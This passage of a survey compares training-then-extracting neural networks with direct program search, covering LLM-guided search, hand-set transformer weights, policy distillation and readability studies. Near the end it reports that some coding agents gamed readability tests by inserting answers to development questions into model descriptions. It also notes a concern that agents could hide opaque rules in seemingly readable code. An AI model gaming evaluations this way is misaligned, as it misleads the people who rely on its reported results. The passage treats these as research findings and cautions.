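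Even with these savings, programs took more calls than direct answers to reach a given score. One direct answer per test input took an average of 1.39 calls per task and scored 63.8. Sampling programs with evolution needed 5.16 calls to reach that score, and sampling alone needed 9.9.

Evolution added about as much as doubling the number of sampled programs would have. Starting from one program written by the model, with no further model calls, evolution solved 9.9 more tasks than submitting that program unchanged. Starting from two, it solved 9.2 more. But in three attempts at each of the 120 tasks, evolution without a language model never found a program that fitted every demonstration.

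This failure doesn't occur in every domain. The researchers also evolved decoders for quantum error correction, programs that use noisy measurements to infer which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. Evolution from random code produced decoders with error rates just above 4%, compared with 5.53% for a fast reference decoder. Starting from a language model's programs lowered the rate to 3.17%, but in five matched comparisons it never beat starting from experts' published decoders.

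They ran AlphaEvolve on the same problem. In the restricted language, it generated 5,144 programs using 167 million tokens, and the best had an error rate of 4.26%. When it could write any Python, it found a decoder with an error rate of 1.95%, the lowest in the comparison, but this decoder took about three times as long to run. As with the grid puzzles, restricting programs to a vocabulary that people can audit reduced accuracy somewhat.

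The ARC figures come mainly from one model, one benchmark and one domain-specific language. A partial repeat with a newer model from the same family, Gemini 3.8 Flash, widened the gap. With eight samples, direct answering scored 110.2, against 73.0 for Python programs and 67.0 for programs in the restricted language. Both models may have seen the public tasks during training, which could have inflated the direct-answering scores in particular. All four researchers are affiliated with the company Gibran.AI and were testing their own search method, so a repeat by an outside group would make the results more convincing.

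### Writing the weights by hand

A language model can also propose a readable neural network. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a method for this in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. The proposer is an agent, a language model that can run code and act on the results. It writes code that sets the weights of a small transformer directly, and it may not use gradient descent or any other kind of fitting. After each version, the evaluator reports the transformer's accuracy on 200 examples, and the agent revises the code. A run lasts 30 to 50 rounds.

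One of these networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers with a version of Euclid's algorithm. It repeatedly replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), which has the same greatest common divisor. For 84 and 36, the steps are

(84, 36) → (48, 36) → (12, 36) → (24, 12) → (12, 12) → (0, 12) → (12, 0),

and the answer is 12. One step takes three simple units. If p is A − B or zero, whichever is larger, and q is B − A or zero, whichever is larger, then |A − B| = p + q and min(A, B) = A − p, so the third unit only has to carry A.

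The network repeats this step 1,000 times. Someone who knows the algorithm can work out that this is just enough for three-digit numbers, because the slowest pairs, such as 999 and 1, take exactly 1,000 steps. The same network would fail on some four-digit pairs, even if it could accept them as input, and its accuracy on three-digit examples would not reveal that limit.

The agent used Claude Opus 5.5 to write networks for 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and date conversion. All 26 runs, two per task, reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. The smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 parameters. The weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 was nearly as accurate, but its networks had a median of 100,000 parameters.

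Tasks without a known algorithm were harder. The agent's best network for judging the sentiment of a sentence looks for 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses the sentiment of positive ones that follow a negation. The networks for sentiment and two other language tasks did better than always giving the most common answer, but the network for recognising paraphrases did worse.

### Comparisons with trained networks

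Mehta and colleagues also used the method to predict brain activity. The agent writes code that computes features of an image, a story or a sound, and an ordinary linear regression then fits those features to the brain recordings. The regression is the only part of the predictor that is trained.

For images, the baselines were seven classical models of vision, such as banks of filters that detect edges, and AlexNet, a trained image-recognition network. After 600 rounds of search, the final program had 865 lines. On a dataset not used in the search, it predicted responses in early visual areas with a correlation of 0.443, compared with 0.400 for the best classical model. AlexNet did about as well as the program there. In higher visual areas, the program's correlation was 0.317, compared with 0.256 for the best classical model and 0.391 for AlexNet.

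For sounds, the agent's features scored 0.074 on hidden recordings, above standard acoustic features but below Whisper, a trained speech model, which scored 0.082.

For stories, the baseline was the trained language model GPT-2 XL. The agent's score jumped from 0.067 to 0.104, past GPT-2 XL's 0.079, but reading the code exposed a fault in the data. The new features recorded only how far into the story each word came. Brain responses were abnormally high at the start of every scan and abnormally low at the end, whatever the story was about, and the features had captured that pattern. When the researchers left out the ends of the scans, the model with these features scored 0.023 on new stories, below the previous model's 0.030. They then ran a new search on trimmed data, which reached 0.085 compared with GPT-2 XL's 0.083.

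### How the researchers judged readability

A language model audited every saved network for broken rules and for edits that it couldn't interpret. This was needed because nothing in the set-up prevented the agent's own code from fitting the weights to data. For the 17 algorithmic and language tasks, the researchers also changed the task data and reran the code to see whether the weights changed. With Opus, the weights changed in none of the versions they could check, but they couldn't check 31 of the 1,334. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the weights changed in 84 of 1,341 versions, and the researchers couldn't check another 215.

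They also tested whether a short description captured each network. Opus described the network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session had to rebuild it from that description and the task. On the algorithmic tasks, every rebuilt network was 100% accurate, but sessions that received no description also reached 100%, so accuracy alone is weak evidence. The difference in size is stronger evidence. The rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while those built without a description had 2,043 times as many.

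Descriptions worked less well for the large vision program. Networks rebuilt from a 185-word description scored 0.451, compared with 0.488 for the original and 0.430 for simple edge filters, so they recovered only 37% of the original's advantage over the filters.

Mehta and colleagues also inspected networks themselves, but all the measured tests used language models as readers. Simulatability is about human readers, and a description such as "tropical decoder" or "Gaussian copy head" may be useful to Opus but meaningless to most people. The project cost about $17,500 in model calls, over half of it for exploratory runs.

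### Relying on an opaque proposer

People can read the programs in this section, but they come from a network that no one can read, and no one can trace in detail why it proposed one program and not another. Training that network on a huge amount of human-written code was also very expensive, and sample counts don't include that expense.

The origin of some results doesn't matter because they can be checked completely. In a cap set of 512 lists, any two lists determine the only third that could complete a forbidden triple, so a computer can verify the set by going through all 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third list is never in it. The same goes for the 48-multiplication procedure, which algebra can verify, and for a program that someone has proved correct on every input it will receive.

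A program's origin matters more when the evaluator covers only part of what the user wants. On 38 of the ARC tasks, passing the demonstrations was not enough, and a high score on the brain recordings came from a fault in the data. In such cases, the user relies partly on the model's tendency to propose sensible programs, a tendency nobody can inspect. Long programs add to the problem because tests may never reach some of their branches. Mehta and colleagues warn that stronger agents will need continued vetting in case they hide opaque rules in apparently readable code.

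A language model may have seen the solution to a benchmark problem in its training data, so a high score doesn't show that it discovered the solution. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that results better than any previously known, such as the 512-element cap set, can't simply have come from memory. This is a good argument for open problems, but it doesn't apply to public test sets such as the ARC tasks.

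Training on human code also affects which programs the model is likely to propose. Romera-Paredes and colleagues see this as an advantage over older genetic programming, because the results resemble code that people write. But the model may rarely propose unfamiliar algorithms. Mehta and colleagues found that their agents combined known ideas and did not invent new computational principles, while gradient descent produced the wave method for modular addition without any human code to imitate. If a language model finds no program, one may still exist, whereas an exhaustive search can rule out every program up to a given length.

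A program that a language model writes also doesn't explain how the model reaches its own answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 21 ARC tasks by answering directly that it didn't solve with any program method, in the restricted language or in Python. It solved them by some internal process that its programs didn't capture. Extraction aims to recover such a process, but its methods don't yet work on models of this size. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest, but did not try, asking the model to write a program that explains an answer it has already given. Such a program could reproduce the answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it.

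## Is it cheaper to train and extract than to search?

Neither method always takes less work. On small, exact tasks, direct search has usually taken less computation than training a network. On control tasks such as driving, a trained network has made good programs much easier to find, but only by providing behavior for the programs to imitate. Nobody in those experiments read an algorithm from the network's weights. Nobody has yet managed extraction from large networks, so how much work it would take is unknown.

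### The argument for training first

Tegmark and Omohundro argue for training a network and then moving what it has learned into code. Their argument has three premises:

- Program search is combinatorial, with exponentially many candidates and no gradient to guide it.
- Networks learn well because they are differentiable, not because they are inscrutable.
- Ordinary code can run a learned algorithm just as well as the network can. It may even be faster on some tasks, such as interpolating between data points in a few dimensions.

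But training first is cheaper only if

cost of training + cost of extraction < cost of search.

The premises are reasons to expect training to be easy and search to be hard, but none of them limits how hard extraction can be. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that people still do most extraction with hand-crafted techniques, and they list automating it as an open challenge.

Moving a network into code is easy if nobody needs to understand the result. A network is already a formula, so a programmer can write out every multiplication and addition. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) converts small networks into plain Python this way to compare them fairly with decision trees. The resulting code is no simpler than the network, and the hard part of extraction is finding a shorter description.

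A search can be practical even with exponentially many candidates. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves are optimistic about automating the search for mathematical proofs, though they describe it as a search through exponentially many strings. One reason is that constraint solvers such as Microsoft's Z3 already do well on practical problems with exponentially many possible solutions. The same solvers can search for programs.

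### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

*TerpreT* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) compared gradient descent with discrete methods on the same problems. In its system, the user describes how programs run and leaves the program itself unknown. The simplest example is a tape on which each new bit depends on the two before it. The unknown program is a table of four bits, so there are 16 possible programs, including exclusive-or.

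The system translates this description for four methods. Gradient descent replaces each unknown choice with probabilities, much as Transformer Programs use mixtures. Integer programming treats the problem as linear constraints on whole numbers. The other two, Z3 and Sketch, use constraint solving.

The comparison used 12 tasks, each with at most 16 examples. The discrete methods had one run of up to four hours per task. For gradient descent, Gaunt and colleagues tried 120 combinations of training settings with 20 random starts each, or 2,400 runs. The table shows gradient descent's success rate under its best settings and the time each discrete method took for half of the tasks.

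| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent | Integer programming | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert a string of bits | 10⁴ | 100% | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Subtract 1 in binary | 10⁹ | 25% | 192 s | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Add three bits | 10¹³ | 0% | 38 s | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Add two 2-bit numbers | 10²² | 0% | 3.6 hours | 174 s | 355 s |
| Linked list, basic blocks | 10³³ | 0% | unsolved | unsolved | 92 minutes |
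| Linked list, assembly | 10²⁹ | 0% | unsolved | unsolved | 17 s |

Sketch solved all 12 tasks, Z3 and integer programming solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six. The size of the search space is a poor guide to how long a search takes. At 3,000 programs per second, trying all 10²² candidates for the two-bit adder would take about 100 billion years, but Z3 needed less than three minutes because a solver can rule out huge groups of programs at once.

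Failed training runs also add to the time gradient descent takes. On one task not shown in the table, only 1 of 2,400 runs succeeded. At about 812 seconds each, the runs would take more than 22 days one after another, whereas Sketch solved the task in about nine minutes.

The last two rows show how much the choice of programming language matters. "Basic blocks" and "assembly" can express the same programs, but assembly favours straight-line code with few branches. Sketch solved the linked-list task about 330 times as fast in assembly as in basic blocks.

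### Why gradient descent gets stuck on parity

Gaunt and colleagues also built a task that is easy for discrete methods but hard for gradient descent. The task is to recover a hidden string of K bits from the parity (exclusive-or) of each neighbouring pair. A discrete method can guess the first bit and then work out the rest one at a time.

Suppose that every parity is 0, so all the bits must be equal. Gradient descent stores a probability for each bit and adjusts all of them together. It may settle on 0s in one part of the string and 1s in another. Consider a bit between the two parts, with a probability p of being 1. It agrees with its left neighbour, a 0, with probability 1 − p, and with its right neighbour, a 1, with probability p. If training maximises the product

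p(1 − p),

it will choose p = 1/2 and leave the bit undecided. A real solution requires changing the whole run of 1s to 0s, or the reverse, but no small step in that direction improves the fit.

A long string can split into such runs in exponentially many ways. In the longer version of the paper, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) prove that the number of local optima, where training can get stuck like this, grows exponentially. The experiments show the effect:

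| Length of string | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, standard settings | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful runs, best settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |

TerpreT uses gradient descent to look for the program itself, so it doesn't directly test Tegmark and Omohundro's argument, which concerns ordinary networks with many spare weights. Gaunt and colleagues found that gradient descent worked best when the program representation had redundant parameters, which supports the case for training a large network first. It also means that making a program representation differentiable is not enough for gradient descent to work well. But redundancy makes extraction harder. Spare units tripled the length of one program from the Discrete Transformer.

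The comparison is also ten years old, and it covers only small programs that handle exact symbols. Gaunt and colleagues didn't expect source code to be a good representation for tasks such as classifying images. They remained hopeful about gradient methods for problems that involve perception, and about using machine learning to guide a discrete search.

### Does extraction need a search of its own?

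Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who posts online as scasper, objects that mechanistic interpretability already involves program synthesis or something close to it. To explain a network, an analyst needs a hypothesis about which algorithm it runs, and finding one means searching for a program. People can do this search in their heads for a small network that adds numbers. Casper thinks interpretability researchers missed the connection and so did a lot of unproductive work on toy problems.

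One commenter replied that the connection was possible but far from obvious, and that solving toy problems has often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper agreed that this was plausible but called the argument hand-wavy. He compared the work to having people write simple algorithms for tasks like modular addition and calling that program synthesis research. He said toy work should eventually lead to competitive engineering, and that he saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of research on circuits.

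The automated methods covered earlier partly support Casper, since MIPS and the Discrete Transformer both end with a search for formulas. But a trained network can make that search much smaller by providing intermediate values.

Suppose the target is an expression with ten operators, in the small language whose candidates we counted for exclusive-or. Trying every expression of that length would take about 44,000 years. If we can read a value computed halfway through from the network's activity, we can search instead for two expressions with five operators each, the second of which can use that value as an extra variable. There are about 42 million candidates for the first and 159 million for the second. Checking them all takes about 19 hours. Tegmark and Omohundro make the same point about proofs, noting that 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ is far smaller than 2²ⁿ.

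This saving depends on the network computing a useful intermediate value and on someone being able to find it. Casper's objection therefore shows that the comparison must count the effort of searching for both methods, not that training is useless.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger doubts more broadly that training first makes the problem easier. Researchers can start with deep learning, which produces capable systems they don't understand, and try to understand them, or they can start with systems they understand and try to make them more capable. Krueger's intuition is that both groups will run into the same underlying difficulty. If so, training first only postpones that difficulty, and reverse engineering is no easier than building a well-understood system.

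Krueger considers whether reverse engineering might be preferable because it starts with a network that already works, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one. This argument assumes that people can reliably recognise a good explanation of a network. They may not be able to, given the dispute over whether Gao and colleagues' small circuits reflect what the full model does.

A commenter replied that well-designed systems can also be hard to understand. A large codebase may have bugs and interactions that its engineers didn't intend, even if it is well commented, so its developers would still need something like reverse engineering. Krueger agreed that testing was needed, but he thought the main obstacle was people's limited ability to understand an explanation of such a complex system. He saw no reason why reverse engineering would make the explanation easier to understand.

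### A trained network as a driving teacher

In a control task, a program repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action using a rule called a policy. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

Control is difficult for direct search because there are no examples of correct actions. The search can only run each candidate program and add up its reward, and in a racing task, a small change to the program can turn a good lap into a crash. A trained network can provide these examples because it can choose an action for any situation.

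Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to find programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Their method, NDPS, works as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a network to drive.
2. The network drives a lap, and the computer records what it observes and does.
3. The computer searches for a program that chooses similar actions, trying shorter program outlines first and adjusting the numbers in each.
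4. The program drives a lap, and the network labels each situation it meets with the action the network would have taken.
5. The computer adds these examples to its collection and looks for a better program, repeating the process until the reward stops improving.

The researchers also supplied a sketch of the program, which could switch between several standard controllers. Each controller adds three terms: the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in a sensor reading. One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the 29 sensors. Its target engine speed is 0.44, on the simulator's scale, when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, and 0.40 otherwise.

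Verma and colleagues tested what happened when they left out parts of the method. Each search had a limit of twelve hours.

| Method | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54 | 1:50 |
| NDPS | 1:02 | 2:39 |
| NDPS without if-statements | 1:02 | 2:45 |
| Search without the network | 2:07 | no program |
| NDPS without labels for the program's own laps | no program | no program |
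| NDPS without the sketch | no program | no program |

With the network's help, the search found a program that was twice as fast on the easier track, and it succeeded on the harder track, where the unaided search failed. But the network didn't help when it labelled only its own laps, because a program that drifted off the network's path had no examples of how to recover. Human knowledge mattered just as much, since the search failed without the sketch even when it had the network.

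The program was also slower than its teacher, by 13% on the easier track and 45% on the harder one. This shows that a program in a readable language can lose some of what the network learned. It doesn't contradict the claim that code can run any learned algorithm, because the sketch allowed only a narrow range of programs.

### How many networks have to be trained?

The compute needed to train a teacher includes the runs that fail. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) trained new networks on the same two tracks. Of 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the easier track, and 4 of 15 learned to complete the harder one. At those rates, getting one working network takes an average of 2.3 training runs on the easier track and 3.75 on the harder one.

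They wanted to find out why Verma and colleagues' programs had finished four unfamiliar tracks on which the networks had crashed. They suspected that the programs coped because they drove more slowly, and tested this by changing the reward to

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|,

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The original reward had β = 1. When the car points straight along the track, the reward is V(β − |d|), so halving β halves the distance from the centre at which driving faster stops paying off.

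| Track | Original network | NDPS program | Cautious network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier training track | 0:54 | 1:02 | 1:17 |
| New track: G-Track-2 | crashed | 1:41 | 1:48 |
| New track: E-Road | crashed | 1:52 | 1:54 |
| Harder training track | 1:50 | 2:39 | 2:24 |
| New track: Alpine 2 | crashed | 3:17 | 3:13 |
| New track: Ruudskogen | crashed | 3:20 | 2:46 |

Among the cautious networks that learned their training track, 76% also completed G-Track-2 and 69% completed E-Road. All four that learned the harder track completed both of its test tracks. Someone who only wants a car that can handle new tracks may therefore not need to produce a program, although these networks are still unreadable.

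A teacher may also behave in ways that no program in the language can copy. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced PROPEL, which trains the network to stay close to what the programs can express. This avoids wasting training on skills that the program can't use.

### From a network to a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which turns a trained policy into a decision tree. Despite the title, this is distillation, not extraction. Like NDPS, VIPER lets the student act and has the network label the situations it encounters.

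VIPER also gives more importance to situations where a mistake would be costly. It weights each situation s by

V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control and Q(s, a) is the reward if the first action is a and the network takes over afterwards. For example, if the network would go on to collect 150 points but the worst action would leave only 5, the weight is 145. If every action leads to about 150 points, the weight is close to zero, so the tree doesn't need extra branches to copy the network there.

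| Task | Tree size | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The highest possible reward is 200 for the pole and 21 for Pong. Making the Pong tree took 80 rounds of ten sampled games each, in addition to training the network. Without the weighting, a tree that played perfectly needed 7,967 nodes. VIPER's trees can still be larger than necessary, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

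Bastani and colleagues also compared VIPER with fitted Q iteration, which learns a decision tree without a trained policy to copy. After 200,000 trial runs on the pole task, fitted Q iteration reached a reward of 104.3, while VIPER reached 200. Their count for VIPER includes the trial runs used to train its network, so the comparison covers both training and extraction.

However, this shows only that VIPER beats one rather weak competitor. A three-node tree tests one measurement and chooses between two actions. The pole task has four measurements, so with 100 possible thresholds for each and two ways to assign the actions, there are only 800 trees to try. Testing each one ten times would take 8,000 trial runs. Unless the right threshold falls between the 100 values, even this crude search would find a good tree far more efficiently than fitted Q iteration.

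Kohler and colleagues used distillation on a much larger scale, turning trained networks from a public collection into about 40,000 policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and much smaller networks. Each experiment ran on ordinary processors with a four-hour limit. Distillation can therefore take little computation when someone else has already trained the networks.

The distilled policies almost always matched their teachers on simple control problems but on average fell short of them on simulated robots and Atari games. None of them solved Seaquest, where 180 numbers describe each state, compared with 20 in Pong. The best balance of simplicity and reward came from a decision tree on Pong and a small network on a lunar-landing task, so someone with a new task may have to try several kinds of program.

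### Searching for policies without a network

Other work has found good policies by searching the space of programs directly. Much of it uses Karel, a simple language for a robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Karel programs can contain loops and conditions such as "the way ahead is clear".

The LEAPS system tries to make the space of programs smoother before searching it. It trains a network to represent programs as lists of numbers, with similarly behaving programs close together, then searches over those lists for a program that earns a high reward. This applies Tegmark and Omohundro's idea about learning in a continuous space to the programs themselves.

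*Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) tested whether searching the learned space worked better than searching ordinary programs directly. For the direct search, it used hill climbing, which starts with a program, tries some variations and moves to one that earns more reward. This significantly outperformed the best methods that searched learned spaces, and it was less likely to get stuck. The space of ordinary programs needed no training and was about as good by the measure used to train the learned space.

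*Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) treats this kind of search as the state of the art on Karel and adds a language model to write the starting programs. Hill climbing then starts from those programs and considers more variations as it goes on. The method again uses a trained network, but other people have already trained it, and it needs no training on Karel.

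Networks can also do well on Karel tasks. Rajabpour and colleagues trained a simple network that received the same limited observations as the programs, plus its own last action. They compared it with LEAPS on the original small grids and on much larger ones. A score of 1 is perfect.

| Task | LEAPS, small grid | LEAPS, 100 × 100 | Network, small grid | Network, 100 × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
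| Solve a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top off markers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest markers | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

These scores support the idea that networks are good at learning, but they don't show that training and extraction would take fewer resources than search. Nobody extracted a program from these networks, and hill climbing is a stronger competitor than LEAPS.

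Searching without a teacher can also take more preparation, because some methods need carefully designed low-level actions to make learning easier (*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Karel comes with such actions built in, so direct search may look better there than on a task where someone has to design them.

### An itemised account

A full comparison has to include human work and failed attempts as well as the final run. The figures below, from systems covered in this and earlier sections, are for different tasks, so they can't be added into one total for each approach.

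| Item | Train and extract | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Training | MIPS: five networks per size, with at least 41 million examples each | None, unless a network guides the search |
| Architecture search | MIPS: up to about 100 sizes | None, but someone has to choose a language |
| Analysis | Weight-sparse transformers: about a day per circuit | None needed to obtain the code |
| Candidate evaluation | Formulas for parts of the algorithm | Usually the main cost; about a million samples for FunSearch |
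| Human labour | Forming and testing hypotheses, or automating this | Designing a language, sketch or evaluator |
| Reuse across tasks | One network can teach many programs, but each new network needs its own analysis | Libraries and evaluators can serve related tasks |

Training five networks of one size on the exclusive-or task takes at least 205 million examples. Trying every expression with up to three operators on all four rows of the truth table takes about 143,000 evaluations. That rises to about 172 million with up to five operators and about 6.5 billion with up to six. By this rough count, search takes less work than training for formulas with up to five operators. The real limit is probably higher, because a training example takes much more arithmetic than evaluating a short formula, and search can skip equivalent programs.

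Training also needs a source of correct answers. Labeling 41 million examples by hand is impractical, so the answers must come from a simulator, a large body of records or a program that already does the task. The TerpreT searches used at most 16 examples. A small set is easier to collect, but the search is more likely to find a program that fits it only by accident.

Architecture search can multiply the compute needed for training. MIPS skips most of its candidate layouts but could still try roughly 100 sizes before reaching the end of its list. With five networks per size, that is about 500 training runs before it looks for a smaller network that also works. Direct search avoids these runs, but a poor choice of language can require just as much extra compute, as the 330-fold difference on the linked-list task shows.

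The effort needed for analysis is the hardest to predict. It can grow faster than the effort needed for training, as it does when MIPS labels clusters, and the analysis may fail after training is complete. MIPS succeeds about half the time, so each extracted program takes about twice as much effort as a single attempt, if failed attempts take as much effort as successful ones.

Both routes need skilled people, but at different stages. In direct search, most of the human work comes before the search starts. Experts using AlphaEvolve, for example, spent months refining their evaluators. Extraction needs people after training, to work out what the network does. Distillation with NDPS needed both a trained network and a human-written sketch.

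Reuse can change which method takes less work. Spread over all its training tasks, DreamCoder's day of learning comes to between 2.4 and 24 processor-hours per task. The full run is a lot of computation for one program but reasonable for a hundred related ones. Similarly, Kohler and colleagues could distil thousands of policies because the networks already existed. When a company has already trained a network for other reasons, the comparison is between analysing that network and starting a new search, without counting the training.

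## Can a person understand the program that comes out?

People can usually work through a short program more reliably than even a small neural network, but writing an algorithm as code doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. Researchers often call their programs readable without testing them on readers. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), for example, describes its job-scheduling programs as human-readable and leaves studies with people to future work. One of its rules is

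if 1.00 + 0.79 LD − 0.84 AM + 1.20 AO − 0.84 JD − 1.84 ST > 0, then MWR.

Anyone with a calculator can check whether the rule applies. To understand it, a reader also has to know that AO means the available operations, ST means how much their durations vary, and MWR means giving priority to the largest remaining workload.

### What code adds

Much of the benefit of code is that the reader can skip parts of a good program. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations that one decision tree needed for two inputs. One input took 17 and the other 32, because each follows a single path through the tree. An ordinary network does all its multiplications for every input.

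Meaningful variable names also help. According to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), they let programmers work from the top down, starting with an idea of what the code is for. Some experimenters therefore replace them with meaningless names, so that people have to work out the code from its syntax. Extracted algorithms start out with meaningless names. The variables in a MIPS program are just letters, so a reader has to work out, for example, that one of them is a carry.

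Software engineers face a similar problem with compiled programs, which usually lack the original variable names. *DIRE* (2019) introduced a system that learns to guess those names, using code from 164,632 compiled programs. Its guesses matched the originals up to 74.3% of the time. An algorithm extracted from a neural network has no original names, so nobody can score guesses this way.

Program length, the usual rough guide to readability, does not distinguish between working out a single action and reading the whole program. Kohler and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each task without human readers, using running time for the first and size in bytes for the second. A balanced decision tree with 1,023 nodes is long to read, but working out any one answer takes only nine tests. For someone who wants an overview, a compact network may be easier to read than a very deep tree. Kohler and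 colleagues also rewrite every policy in plain Python. Without this step, policies of very different sizes would get nearly the same score.

Formulas of the same length can also differ in how hard they are to interpret. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), participants reproduced 25 formulas and rated how hard each was to interpret. They rated longer and more deeply nested formulas as harder, but they also rated some formulas harder than others of the same size. A few compact blocks made a formula easier to interpret.

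*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) turned survey answers like these into a readability score and used it to guide genetic programming. This gave significantly better results than minimising size. A search for the shortest program may therefore miss a clearer one that is slightly longer.

### Testing people on trees and networks

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) distinguishes two ways to test whether people understand a model. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for a changed version of that input. The study measured people's accuracy before and after they saw an explanation, since people can often guess the answer without one.

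Slack and colleagues gave both kinds of task to 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted to a yes or no) and a small neural network. The study presented the tree as a diagram and the other two models as worksheets that guided people through each multiplication and addition.

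After working out the model's answer, participants saw a slightly different input and had to give the model's answer to that one. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Guessing would be right half the time on either question.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
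| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

When the input was changed, people predicted the network's output no better than chance could explain. Of those who had run the network correctly, 61% also predicted the effect of the change, compared with 83% for the tree. So people can follow a procedure step by step without being able to predict what it will do when its input changes.

Some people spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that needs more than about 100 operations, but only the networks in their study were that large, so the type of model could be the cause instead. The difference in format may also have favoured the trees. The inputs had names like a and b, and nobody asked participants to explain the rule, so the study tested how well people could calculate more than how well they understood the model.

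Slack and colleagues describe six earlier experiments by Lage and colleagues, each with 150 people, on sets of if-then rules. People took longer to answer questions about more complex sets, but their accuracy wasn't significantly linked to complexity.

Seeing how a model works can even make people worse at catching its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People were best at simulating the models whose workings they could see, but they were worse at noticing and correcting those models' sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. An auditor who wants to catch errors should therefore not rely on a high simulatability score.

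### Language models as stand-in readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, especially if the readers have to be programmers. Some researchers use language models instead. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023), one language model describes a program in words and another tries to rebuild it from the description. The closer the rebuilt program is to the original, the higher the score. Deliberately scrambled code scored lower. This is a reasonable check on the method, but it relies on the assumption that scrambled code is harder to read.

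Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, used a language model's understanding as a target for search. They had coding agents invent models that predict well from tables of data and that GPT-4o could understand from a printed description. GPT-4o answered questions from 200 tests, such as what a model would predict for a given input or which input would produce a given output. For the formula

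y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01,

it passed three sample tests but failed one that asked for an input, although the formula contains everything needed to work it out.

Ordinary linear regression passed 69% of the tests that the agents hadn't seen, and TabPFN, an accurate but opaque neural network, passed 17%. One of the new models, HingeEBM, passed 71% and predicted nearly as well as TabPFN. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar scores, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. But Singh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well these tests measure readability for people.

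Some of the agents got around the tests by putting answers to the development questions directly into a model's printed description, so its score dropped on new questions. HingeEBM prints a simplified linear equation but makes its predictions with a more precise model, so someone who fully understands the printed equation still understands only an approximation of the program that runs.

Stand-in readers can also get the right answer without using the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tries to correct for this by subtracting a baseline:

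simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference is often small. Language models had to predict the outputs of text classifiers, including one that sorts biographies by profession. The classifiers were right on half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the true answer would score 50%. On several datasets, language models that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70%, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes.

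Good and bad explanations could also score the same. One method linked "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Both averaged 71.2% on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

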